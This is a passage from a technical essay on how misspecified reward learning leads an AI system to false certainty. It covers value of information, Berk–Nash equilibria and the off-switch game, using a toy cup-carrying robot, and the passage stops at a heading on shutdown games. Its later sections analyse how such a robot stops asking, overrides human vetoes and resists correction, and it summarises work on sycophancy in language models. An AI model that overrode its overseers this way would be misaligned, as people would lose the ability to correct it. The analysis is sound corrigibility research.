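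Optimising a learned reward also changes which situations matter, because a model trained to earn a high learned reward produces more of the responses that this reward overrates. In the notation above, q(s) therefore depends on the hypothesis itself. For this reason, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by how much true reward the resulting policy earns, not by prediction error on the original data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. The preference data favour the spurious part, although it has no bearing on whether a response is acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, the learned reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the true acceptance rate. For the cup robot, the spurious part is the lowness of the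 path. If the robot could design its own path, it would look for the lowest one available, however close that came to the person.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a guarantee for the favourable case. It bounds the reward a model loses by being trained on an imperfect judge instead of the true reward. The bound is proportional to the variance of the judge's error on the data used to calibrate it, multiplied by a coverage factor that grows if those data poorly represent what the model could produce after training. The calibration data must include everything the starting model can produce. A cup robot that has seen only A has no coverage of B, so its perfect fit in A guarantees nothing about B.

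The work from 2025 and 2026 does not change the earlier account. It makes the dependence on the data explicit for current training methods, and its guarantees hold only if the data cover the situations where the system will act.

### When convergence is harmless

A robot that picks the option with the highest reward only needs a hypothesis that puts the best option first in every situation the robot will meet. Such a hypothesis does no harm, even if it has the wrong features, the wrong weights and poor predictions. If the person's home only produces situation A, the robot will choose as well with the low-path hypothesis as it would with the true reward.

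*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines two standards for a learned reward. The weaker standard requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, where a policy is a rule for acting in every state. The stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies the same way. A robot that can find an optimal policy needs only the weaker standard, but one that has to pick the best of several flawed policies may need the stricter one.

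Two rewards that meet either standard in one environment still meet it when the starting state changes. Changing the mix of A and B is such a change, so a hypothesis that is right in both situations stays right at any mix. The guarantee doesn't extend to environments where actions have different effects or later rewards are weighted differently. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard learning methods can guarantee the right optimal policies in those environments, even if their model of the person is correct.

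A stand-in feature is therefore safe as long as it stays correlated with the feature it stands in for. The cup robot's designer could rely on that correlation only if they knew which feature was missing, and then they could have added that feature.

### Missing features and superfluous ones

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when a robot has too few or too many features. At each step of their simulation, a person ordered one of ten actions, and the robot could obey or do something else. Each action had ten features with randomly drawn values, and the person's reward was a weighted sum of them. The person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5. The robot found the weights that made the orders so far most probable, then took the best action according to those weights. The researchers measured the robot's autonomy advantage, the average extra reward it earned compared with obeying every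 order.

With the right features, a robot of this kind has a positive advantage in the long run, because it learns to correct the person's mistakes. Extra features left this advantage intact, since the robot could learn that they had no weight, but missing features could make it negative. Compared with a robot that had the true model, one with missing features disobeyed more often and one with extra features disobeyed less. The paper concludes that designers should err towards too many features, and it has the robot obey for a trial period while testing whether any are missing.

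The cup example is a harder case than this simulation because the robot's features are confounded with the missing one. Milli and colleagues drew the feature values independently, so the missing features' effect on the orders looked like noise, and in the long run the robot's remaining weights would keep the right proportions. A robot with five of the ten features would get about 69% of the best possible reward on average, and whether that beats obedience depends on how often the person errs. The cup robot instead learns a weight for something the person doesn't care about, which leads it to the wrong path in B every time.

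A 2026 experiment also suggests that unnecessary features do little harm. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, a system that infers another agent's reward still beat its comparison method when its model included two or five features whose true weight was zero. Adding features protects against a missing one only if one of them is that feature or closely tracks it.

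### Errors in the model of behaviour

Most research on how far an inferred reward can be from the true reward concerns a related problem, a wrong model of how people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this behavioural misspecification and distinguishes it from statistical misspecification, where the model's functions cannot represent what they should.

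Much of this research applies here too, because the belief moves towards the nearest hypothesis whether the reward or the choice model is wrong. But the remedies differ. A better model of how people choose can lead a robot to the true reward if that reward is on its list. The cup robot's choice model is already correct, so working on it would not help.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of behaviour can lead to a badly wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, any data set and any tolerance, the paper constructs a hypothetical person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the robot's model, measured by KL divergence in every state and for every reward. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The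 construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In the paper's illustration, one true reward parameter makes the person a billion times more likely to act within a tiny interval around the observed action. The interval is so narrow that the overall divergence stays small, but it contains the only observation the robot has.

Real people are unlikely to be biased at exactly the recorded points, so Hong and colleagues also derive an average-case bound:

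expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The average is over the states the person visits, and the divergence compares the person's behaviour under the true reward with the model's prediction for that reward. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, including one the paper describes.

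In their experiments, a small error in modelling the person never produced a very wrong reward. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping off course or gave too little weight to the future. In three versions of the Lunar Lander game, simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate ten real people they had recorded playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this policy.

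Each of these tests had a single unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, and the true value was always available. The bound also covers only parameters the robot has. If a robot has seen only A, one could describe the person as someone who likes low paths and behaves strangely in B. The modelling error on the data would then be zero, and the bound, which has no term for distance from the body, would imply that the weight on lowness is correct.

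In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes leave the inferred reward good enough given unlimited data. Under the weaker standard, a robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices still recovers the right optimal policies if the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often. Under the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. A robot that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error under either standard.

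The person in the cup example takes every path sometimes and the best one most often, but the theorem requires more than this to guarantee the weaker standard. Some reward in the robot's set must produce the observed behaviour exactly, and neither of the cup robot's hypotheses does. A robot that gave each path in each situation its own score would meet this requirement and learn to take the far path in both A and B. But it would learn nothing about a path it had never seen, which is why designers use features.

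Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace these pass-or-fail standards with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that for any choice model that varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can move the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1. If the robot is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about the effects of actions, the inferred reward can be off by at least 0.5. They think it may be too difficult to guarantee accurate inference in real situations.

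They also criticise the average-case result of Hong and colleagues because it bounds the squared distance between parameters, which can be tiny for two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders and huge for two that rank them identically. They add that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real data often don't provide, and that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical.

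These objections are sound, but the newer distance can also mislead because it ignores the scale of the reward. If the far path were better by only 0.01, a small shift in the person's choices could reverse the inferred preference, and the distance would be 1 even though the wrong path was barely worse for the person. The negative theorems also show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Together, the two lines of work suggest that inference often degrades gradually, but that nobody can yet guarantee this for a real person.

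*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or who is more random or less random than the learner assumes. If a reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to other environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would, apart from error due to limited data. The cup robot doesn't meet this condition, because no reward it can represent explains the person's choices in both situations.

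Freedman and colleagues studied robots that are wrong about which options a person had. They used four 20-by-20 grid worlds with a goal in one corner and varying amounts of lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to them, and the robot interpreted it as the best of a different set of options. The researchers compared this robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the person's real options, in 24 runs for each of five kinds of error.

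The median loss was zero for every kind, so the error usually didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The exception was when the two sets only partly overlapped and the robot wrongly thought the person could have given the best demonstration. The mean loss was then 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's set instead included all the person's real options, the mean was 0.23.

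In one of the bad cases, the person had two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava were also available, and the chosen route was the worst in that assumed set. The robot concluded that the person wanted a long journey through as much lava as possible, because that reward made the choice look sensible. Similarly, the low-path hypothesis makes the cup robot's data look sensible but has nothing to do with the person's reasons.

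### How narrow the safety margins are

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and co-author of the choice-set study, has raised this sensitivity as a possible objection to assistance games in general. An assistant with exactly the right hypothesis space and model of behaviour would have many of the properties people want, but if the model of behaviour is slightly off, the assistant may learn a slightly wrong reward. In a very powerful system, that error may be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, because a future that omits one part of what people value could lose most of its worth.

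Shah is not sure that it is. People give an enormous amount of evidence that they don't want to be killed, so it may be hard for a wrong model of behaviour to lead an assistant to a reward that permits killing them. A realistic assistant would also learn from what people say, which matters because behaviour alone is weak evidence about outcomes that nobody can currently bring about. A person's daily routine reveals little about which distant futures they would prefer, but they can say that some would be terrible.

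The doubt is strongest for obvious harms that people constantly act to avoid. Almost any useful set of features would track whether people are alive, and a hypothesis that ignored this would predict badly in many situations. The doubt is weaker for a preference that the designer never thought of and that coincides with something else in the data. Every choice the person with the cup makes is evidence about distance, but the robot interprets it as evidence about height and speed. It would misinterpret spoken objections in the same way if it could understand them only as statements about height and speed.

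## How certainty ends the search for information

A robot that has misread a person's choices could still ask the person what they want. Questions take up the person's time, so a sensible robot asks only when it expects the answer to be worth that time. It bases this expectation on its own beliefs. As those beliefs settle on one hypothesis, the expected benefit of asking shrinks towards zero, even if the hypothesis is wrong.

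### What a question is worth to the robot

The value of information is how much better the robot expects to do, by its own beliefs, if it learns something before it acts:

value = Σ P(y) · maxₐ E[r(a) | y] − maxₐ E[r(a)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and P(y) is the robot's probability for each. The first term is the expected reward if the robot hears the answer and then picks the best action a. The second term is the expected reward of the best action without asking. The value is never negative, because the robot can ignore the answer. It is zero unless some answer would change what the robot does.

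Both expectations average over the robot's posterior. A reward outside the hypothesis space has probability zero under that posterior, so it adds nothing to either expectation, however much the person would gain if the robot learned of it.

Suppose the cup robot is about to start a B task and can ask, "Do you prefer low paths or fast ones?" It expects a truthful answer. Let p be the probability it assigns to the low-path hypothesis, with p above one half. If the robot takes the low path without asking, it expects to gain 2p over the worse path. If it asks first, it expects to gain 2. The question is therefore worth 2(1 − p).

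If asking carries a penalty of 0.05 on the same scale, the robot stops asking once p passes 0.975, or odds of 39 to 1. Each choice the person makes multiplies or divides the odds by 7.4, so two more low choices than high ones bring the odds to 55 to 1, which is enough for the robot to stop. A lead of two in either direction takes about four choices on average. In about 65% of runs the robot stops because it believes the person likes low paths, and in the other 35% because it believes they like fast ones.

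With a lead of two for low paths, the robot values the question at 0.036. Yet a truthful answer would save the person 2 each time if the robot asked which path to take before every B task and used the answer only for that task. If the hypothesis space had included the distance reward, with 3% of the probability still on it, asking in a B task would have been worth at least 0.06, and the robot would have kept asking.

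Another problem with the question about low and fast paths is that both answers are wrong. If asked during a B task, the person might say "fast", because the fast path is the far one there. That reduces the loss by 2 in this task, but the robot then also takes the fast path in A, where it passes close to the person. With the training mix of tasks, the average loss rises from 0.8 to 1.2 per task.

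### Whether a long future keeps the robot asking

One reply is that a robot with a long future should keep asking for much longer, because an answer can improve many later tasks. Shah makes this argument about a superintelligent assistant with billions of years ahead of it. It could reasonably spend a thousand years learning one bit about the reward if that bit had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome. Shah therefore expects the assistant to learn the correct reward, "barring misspecification".

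That exception makes a large difference in the cup example if the robot has a million tasks ahead and one answer would settle the matter for all of them. The question is then worth 2,000,000 × (1 − p), and the robot stops asking only at odds of about 40 million to 1.

| Lead of low choices over high | Odds for low-path | Value of asking, one task ahead | Value of asking, a million tasks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
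| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.238 | 238,000 |
| 2 | 55 to 1 | 0.036 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 8.9 million to 1 | 0.0000002 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 66 million to 1 | 0.00000003 | 0.03 |

Multiplying the number of tasks by a million adds ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats to the log-odds the robot needs before it stops asking. At the average drift of 0.305 nats per choice, that takes about 45 more choices. A horizon of 10^24 tasks would add about 181 choices. Because the odds grow exponentially with the number of choices, even a very long horizon only slightly delays the point at which the robot stops asking.

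The longer wait makes the robot more likely to settle on the nearest hypothesis. It stops with the low-path belief in about 94% of runs, up from 65%. But at the training mix, the person loses about 800,000 over the million tasks when the robot holds that belief, compared with 50,000 if it had asked which path to take before every task.

Shah's argument is sound for a reward that the assistant gives a small but nonzero probability. But the cup robot gives the true reward a probability of zero, so asking about it is never worthwhile, however long the horizon.

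### How robots choose their questions

Many systems score questions by information gain, which is the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Unlike the value of information, it also counts knowledge that would not change any action. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering

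The second term is an average over the robot's hypotheses. The formula gives higher scores to questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a robot picking questions this way should stop exactly when even the best available question has a gain smaller than its cost.

For the cup robot, asking the person to choose between two paths gains 0.47 bits at the start, 0.04 bits after a lead of two, and less than 10^−26 bits after 200 typical choices. The robot still can't be sure which path the person will pick, but it attributes all of that uncertainty to randomness in the person's choices, so the two terms cancel.

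*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the stopping rule on simulated users in four environments and found that it came close to the best possible total of information gain minus cost. But the robot's own beliefs determine the gain, so a high total does not show that the robot learned the right reward. The cost in these tests favoured questions whose two options differ mainly in one feature, which people may find easier to interpret, so a cup robot with that cost would ask about height or about speed.

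*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes such questions as removing parts of the hypothesis space, and notes that several closely related Bayesian methods handle only rewards that are linear in preset features. Removing parts of the space cannot add a feature to it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that a more restrictive assumption about how feedback relates to the reward lowers the error the designer can measure but increases the misspecification error, which the designer can't measure. Similarly, a robot may need few questions because its list of hypotheses is short.

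Merker and colleagues' method partly addresses false confidence by resetting the robot's belief about features the person neglected. Ordinary question selection wastes early questions on correcting mistakes from the demonstrations. With the reset, the robot keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated well and concentrates its belief near zero for features that seem irrelevant. When it then chooses questions by information gain, it asks about the neglected features. In a user study, the reset and an explanation of what to attend to each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

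A language model estimates which features are irrelevant. If it wrongly labeled distance from the person as irrelevant, the robot would again have little reason to ask about distance, even with that feature on its list.

A wrong model can also distort the choice of questions. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that in active learning, the learner uses its model both to choose its data and to interpret them. In the cup example, the robot considers a pair of paths from A exactly as informative as a pair from B, because its two hypotheses disagree equally about both. But answers about A favour the low-path hypothesis, and answers about B favour the fast-path one. If the robot broke the tie by always using the first pair on its list, its conclusion would depend on the order of the list.

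Tang and colleagues split the error of a learned model into three parts. The first is the error of the best model available, which no choice of data can reduce. The second is the distance between the learned model and that best one. The third depends on whether the first two errors reinforce or offset each other. Their rule for selecting data favours examples that are informative, resemble the cases the model will be used on, and are likely to make the first two errors offset each other.

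In one test they fitted a straight line to data from a curve. Their rule predicted better than both random selection and the standard rule, which considers only information gain. It also did best at locating sound sources and at timing blood samples in a drug study. None of these tests involved learning a reward. For the cup robot, representative questions would come 60% from A and 40% from B. They would lead the robot to the less harmful of its two hypotheses, but the loss would still be 0.8 per task.

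### When the robot's behaviour selects its data

So far, the robot's beliefs have not affected which situations arise. Now suppose the robot can carry the cup through either of two rooms, and the person still picks the path in each. In the first room, both paths are a little lower, and the choice is always of type A. In the second room, both paths are a little faster, and the choice is always of type B. The two paths within a room differ as before.

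A robot that leans towards the low-path hypothesis prefers the first room, where that hypothesis gives exactly the right probabilities and the log-odds rise five times as fast as at the original mix. It sees no reason to try the second room, because it expects to get less reward there and learn almost nothing. A robot that leans towards the fast-path hypothesis settles in the second room, where that hypothesis predicts equally well.

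Either belief can therefore sustain itself, and which one does depends on chance early in the run. If the robot chooses a room by coin toss whenever it considers the two hypotheses equally likely, the first room it tries determines its final belief in about 83% of runs. The winning hypothesis ends up with a KL divergence of zero on new data, because the robot no longer visits the room where that hypothesis would fail.

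### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists have a general theory of such loops. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, introduced the central concept, which combines Berk's result about wrong models with the idea of an equilibrium. In the case of a single agent, a pattern of actions is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- Every action in the pattern is optimal under that belief.
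- The belief gives probability only to hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the data that those actions produce.

Each room in the cup example, with the belief that goes with it, is an equilibrium of this kind. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian agent's actions converge to a single action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

One of their examples concerns an overconfident worker. Output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. The worker is certain of an ability that is too high and learns only about the return. Suppose true ability is 1, the worker believes it is 2, the true return is 1, and effort a costs a²/2. The best effort is then 1. The worker starts there and expects an output of 3, but the average is 2, so the worker concludes that the return is only 0.667 and cuts effort to match. Output falls again, the estimate drops to 0.625,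 and effort and the estimated return both converge to 0.618. At that effort the wrong model predicts average output exactly, so more data give the worker no reason to change.

Esponda and Pouzo extend the result to agents who value future rewards, provided that the frequencies of actions settle down and any hypotheses tied for nearest to the truth make the same predictions about the actions in use. The agent then expects its next observation to leave its belief unchanged, so it sees no value in learning and chooses the action with the highest expected immediate reward.

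An older concept, self-confirming equilibrium, requires the agent's beliefs to be right about everything its behaviour lets it observe, but allows them to be wrong about actions it never takes. Such an equilibrium can arise even if the agent's model includes the truth. *Which misspecifications persist* examines which equilibria rival models can overturn. They can overturn an equilibrium that depends on wrong beliefs about the actions the agent takes, but not a self-confirming one, because there no rival explains the data better than the agent's own model.

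In the cup example, a distance hypothesis added late would soon become more probable than the low-path one with the original mix of A and B, but would never gain probability relative to it in the first room, where the two predict the same choices. A designer who adds the missing reward late may therefore also have to send the robot back to situations it has stopped visiting.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In its simplified model, an assistant either agrees with the user or gives an honest correction, then learns whether the user approved. The assistant assumes that if the user approves of agreement with probability θ, they approve of honest correction with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who usually approves of both.

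Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and honesty 90% of the time. An assistant that always agrees sees 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6, and concludes that honesty would get only 40%. Because it keeps agreeing, it only tests its predictions about agreement, which are correct. An assistant that is always honest stays honest for the same reason. If the data include both responses, the assistant learns to agree when more than 80% of them are agreement. With a correct model and enough data, it would choose honesty from any such mix.

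Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if users approve of it more than half the time and approve of agreement less than half the time. If users approve of each less than half the time, the assistant switches between the two. They report that tests on six families of language models support the theory. But the theorem depends heavily on the single parameter θ. A large language model can probably represent honesty and agreement separately, so the theorem applies only to the extent that the model learns as if it couldn't.

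### What patience can and cannot do

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) studies an agent that considers two hypotheses, both wrong, and may accept lower rewards now to learn. In the main example, a seller can charge a high, middle or low price. One hypothesis predicts a profit of 1 at the high price and −3 at the low price, and the other predicts the reverse. Both predict 0 at the middle price, so the seller learns nothing there. The true profit is −1.3 at the high and low prices and −0.3 at the middle price.

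At the high price, the average profit is −1.3. This is closer to the −3 predicted by the hypothesis that recommends the low price than to the 1 predicted by the other hypothesis, so the evidence favours the first. At the low price, the evidence favours the hypothesis that recommends the high price. An impatient seller eventually tries the middle price and stays there. A more patient seller, with a discount rate below 6/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in profits, thinks more learning is worth the cost and alternates between the extremes forever. This seller earns an average of −1.3 instead of the −0.3 available at the middle price, and never learns the truth.

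Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that an agent close enough to certainty takes the action with the highest expected immediate payoff, whatever its discount rate. If that action is informative, the agent can remain certain only when the resulting payoffs are closer to the favoured hypothesis's predictions than to its rival's.

They apply this to a choice between a safe option and a risky one. Suppose the safe option pays 3 and the risky one pays 4 on average, but the agent thinks the risky one averages either 0 or 10. Because 4 is closer to 0 than to 10, an agent that starts with the risky option will eventually abandon it for good, though it is the better one. If the risky option averaged 6 and the safe one 7, the agent might stay with the risky option forever.

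The same condition determines whether a long future helps the cup robot. In the two rooms described above, the person's choices reinforce the robot's belief, so with a longer horizon it keeps asking only a little longer. If the rooms are swapped, a robot that favours low paths goes where the low path is close to the person, and the person's choices there push its belief back towards even odds. With one task ahead, it still reaches a lead of two after about 17 choices on average. If it then takes over the carrying and no longer sees the person choose, its belief stays fixed. With a million tasks always ahead, it needs a lead of nine, which would take about 24 million choices on average, so in practice it keeps asking.

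## How certainty ends deference to correction

A robot that has stopped asking questions may still find out that it is wrong if a person steps in to stop it. This works only if the robot defers, which means letting the person approve, correct or stop an action that it could take without asking. A robot that maximises expected reward defers if it expects the person's verdict to improve the outcome, and it bases that expectation on its own beliefs.

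### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. The robot has one action in mind, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It acts at once, bypassing the person, and the result is worth U.
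- It announces the action and waits. The person either lets it proceed, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
- It switches itself off, which is worth 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets an action of value U proceed. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the reward the robot expects if it waits, and the second is the best it can expect on its own. If Δ is positive, the robot waits.

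The robot has an incentive to wait only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would yield U with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. On average, that is never better than choosing the better of acting and standing down.

A rational person lets the action proceed exactly when U is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, whatever the robot believes about U. It is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. For a robot that would otherwise act, Δ equals the harm it expects the person to prevent, which is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss in that case. The proof has the same structure as the argument that free information never has negative value.

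In the cup example, suppose the robot faces a B task and proposes the near path, which is low and slow there. If the person stops it, they carry the cup along the far path themselves, which has value 0. The proposal is worth +2 under the low-path hypothesis and −2 under the fast-path hypothesis, and its real value is −2. Let p, again above one half, be the robot's probability for the low-path hypothesis. The robot expects 4p − 2 from acting alone and 2p from waiting for a verdict that is always right. The incentive to wait is the difference, 2(1 − p), which is also what the question about low and fast paths was worth. It shrinks as p rises but stays positive as long as p is below 1.

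Milli and colleagues proved a matching result for a robot that receives orders. The best Bayesian robot follows every order if and only if the person always gives the best order.

### When the robot is certain

According to a corollary in *The Off-Switch Game*, if a robot puts all its probability on a single value of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Certainty therefore leads the robot to resist correction only when it also thinks the person might err. If it believes the person never errs, it expects the verdict to agree with its own judgement, so waiting and acting are worth the same, Δ is zero, and the robot is indifferent. If it thinks the person might err, it expects that waiting can only turn a right decision into a wrong one, so Δ is negative and it prefers to override.

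Indifference is a weak safeguard because even a small penalty for asking makes the robot prefer to act. Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that each verdict takes a person time and effort, so the best robot will sometimes act without giving the person a chance to stop it. With the asking penalty from the earlier example, the cup robot would stop waiting for a verdict, even from an infallible person, at the same point where it stopped asking questions.

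A robot that believes a person is infallible can still be corrected if that person objects. Even at log-odds of 61, one veto would rule out the low-path hypothesis, because an infallible person would never veto the low path if that hypothesis were true. If the person then approved the low path in an A task, that would rule out the fast-path hypothesis too, and the robot would have proof that its model was wrong.

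People make mistakes, and a robot that assumes they don't will treat every mistake as a true sign of what they want. Freedman and Gleave give the example of a person who approves a plan without noticing its subtly harmful consequences. The robot concludes that the person wants those consequences and later acts on that conclusion.

### When the person can be wrong

Suppose the robot thinks the person's verdict is wrong 1% of the time, whichever verdict is right. (The person's everyday choices between paths were wrong 11.9% of the time, but people presumably take more care over a plan that somebody asks them to approve.) Waiting now loses 2 whenever the person vetoes a good plan and saves 2 whenever they veto a bad one. The incentive to wait becomes

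Δ = 2 · (1 − p − 0.01).

The robot's probability that its own plan is bad is 1 − p, so it waits as long as it considers itself more likely than the person to be wrong. It overrides the person once p passes 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. A net lead of three low choices over high ones is enough, since it brings the odds to 403 to 1.

| Lead of low choices over high | Odds for low-path | Incentive to wait if verdicts are always right | Incentive to wait if 1% are wrong |
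|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.238 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 55 to 1 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 0.005 | −0.015 |
| 30 | over 10^26 to 1 | practically 0 | −0.02 |

With the original mix of situations, it takes eight or nine choices on average for one hypothesis to lead the other by three. In about 72% of runs, the low-path hypothesis is the one that gets ahead. From then on, the robot expects to lose a little by waiting, but the person would actually veto the near path 99% of the time, so waiting would save them 1.98 in every B task. If the robot thought the person's verdicts were only as reliable as their everyday choices, it would override the person sooner, at a lead of two.

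Overriding is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. A robot with well-calibrated beliefs will be right in more than 99% of the cases where it overrides at these odds. But the cup robot is wrong in every B task, because its odds compare the low-path hypothesis only with another wrong one.

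Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any belief about U and any pattern of human error. The robot needs only a few numbers: the odds that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and how often the person vetoes in each case. It prefers to override when

odds that the action is good > (v_bad / v_good) · (L / G),

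where v_bad is the probability that the person vetoes a bad action and v_good the probability that they veto a good one. With 0.99, 0.01 and equal stakes, the right-hand side is 99.

Higher stakes therefore protect deference only slightly. If the fast-path hypothesis implied a loss ten times as large as the possible gain, the threshold would be 990 to 1, which the robot passes at a lead of four. If the loss were a million times the gain, the robot would still pass the threshold at a lead of ten. The robot also counts only harms that one of its hypotheses predicts, so the formula leaves out the harm of scalding the person with a cup that passes too close, however severe the scald might be.

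*The Off-Switch Game* also treats a person who errs more often when less is at stake. This is the Boltzmann-rational person again, with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (The paper uses β for the inverse quantity, converted here.) If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, so its average measures how strongly the verdict depends on the action's value. C is the event that the person corrects the robot by choosing the opposite of what it would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because these corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose from them if they were independent of U.

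As σ falls to zero, the first term vanishes, leaving only the second. With a mean of 2 and a β of about 2.3, which makes the person wrong 1% of the time when the plan's value is 2, Δ falls to −0.02, as in the table. The robot waits only if σ is above about 1.3, where it assigns about a 6% chance to its plan being harmful. This is well above the 1% in the simpler model because most of the harmful cases are only slightly harmful, and the person's verdict is least reliable and matters least in those cases.

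*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different setting. It models a robot that first estimates a person's preferences from a signal they send, then chooses whether to defer. The robot never disables its off-switch if the person is fully rational, but if their rationality is limited, it leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

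A designer might try to preserve deference by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot that gets a noisy reading of a customer's preferences. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait. But the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Deferring more than that made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They conclude that too much confidence makes a robot hard to correct and too little makes it ineffective. The advice to match the posterior is hard to apply to the cup robot, because the Bayesian posterior over its own hypotheses is what makes it overconfident.

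### How the robot interprets a veto

If the person vetoes the near path in a B task, the robot can explain the veto in two ways. Under the low-path hypothesis, the veto was a slip, which has a probability of 0.01. Under the fast-path hypothesis, it was a correct verdict, which has a probability of 0.99. The veto therefore lowers the log-odds of the low-path hypothesis by ln(99), or about 4.6 nats. The person actually objected because the cup would pass too close. That explanation would predict the veto just as well, but it gains no probability because it isn't one of the robot's hypotheses.

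The effect of one veto depends on when it comes. At a lead of two, it is enough to make the fast-path hypothesis slightly more probable. At a lead of three, the robot still gives the low-path hypothesis a probability of 80% after the veto, so it prefers to go ahead anyway. The override threshold is therefore the point at which a veto would no longer change the robot's decision, so the robot stops waiting for one.

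The robot's log-odds average 61 after 200 choices, and reversing a belief that strong takes fourteen vetoes in a row. Suppose the robot faces fourteen B tasks in a row and the person objects each time. The robot takes the near path in the first thirteen despite the objections, and the person loses 26 in reward. By the fourteenth, its log-odds have fallen to about 1.3, so it waits, and the final veto reverses the belief.

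In ordinary use, the vetoes would be mixed with approvals, because the person also approves the low path in A tasks. Each approval raises the log-odds by as much as a veto lowers them. With 60% of tasks in A and 40% in B, approvals and vetoes together raise the log-odds by an average of 0.90 nats per task, about three times as fast as the person's own choices did. The robot can therefore grow more certain of the low-path hypothesis even if the person objects to nearly every near path for years.

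By deferring, a robot can therefore collect the evidence that leads it to stop deferring. A robot that starts at even odds and learns only from verdicts passes the override threshold as soon as the verdicts for one hypothesis outnumber those for the other by two, which takes about four tasks on average.

Fourteen vetoes is also an optimistic figure, because it assumes that the robot never doubts its estimate of the person's reliability. A more realistic model of human error would make the robot harder to correct. If the robot gives a 1% prior probability to the person's verdicts being no better than coin tosses, two vetoes in a row raise that probability to 96%. Coin tosses explain a long run of vetoes much better than a long run of rare slips does, so the low-path hypothesis survives for longer, and the person now needs 83 vetoes in a row to reverse it.

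Even when a correction succeeds, switching to the fast-path hypothesis raises the average loss at the training mix, just as the answer "fast" did earlier.

### Carey's shutdown games

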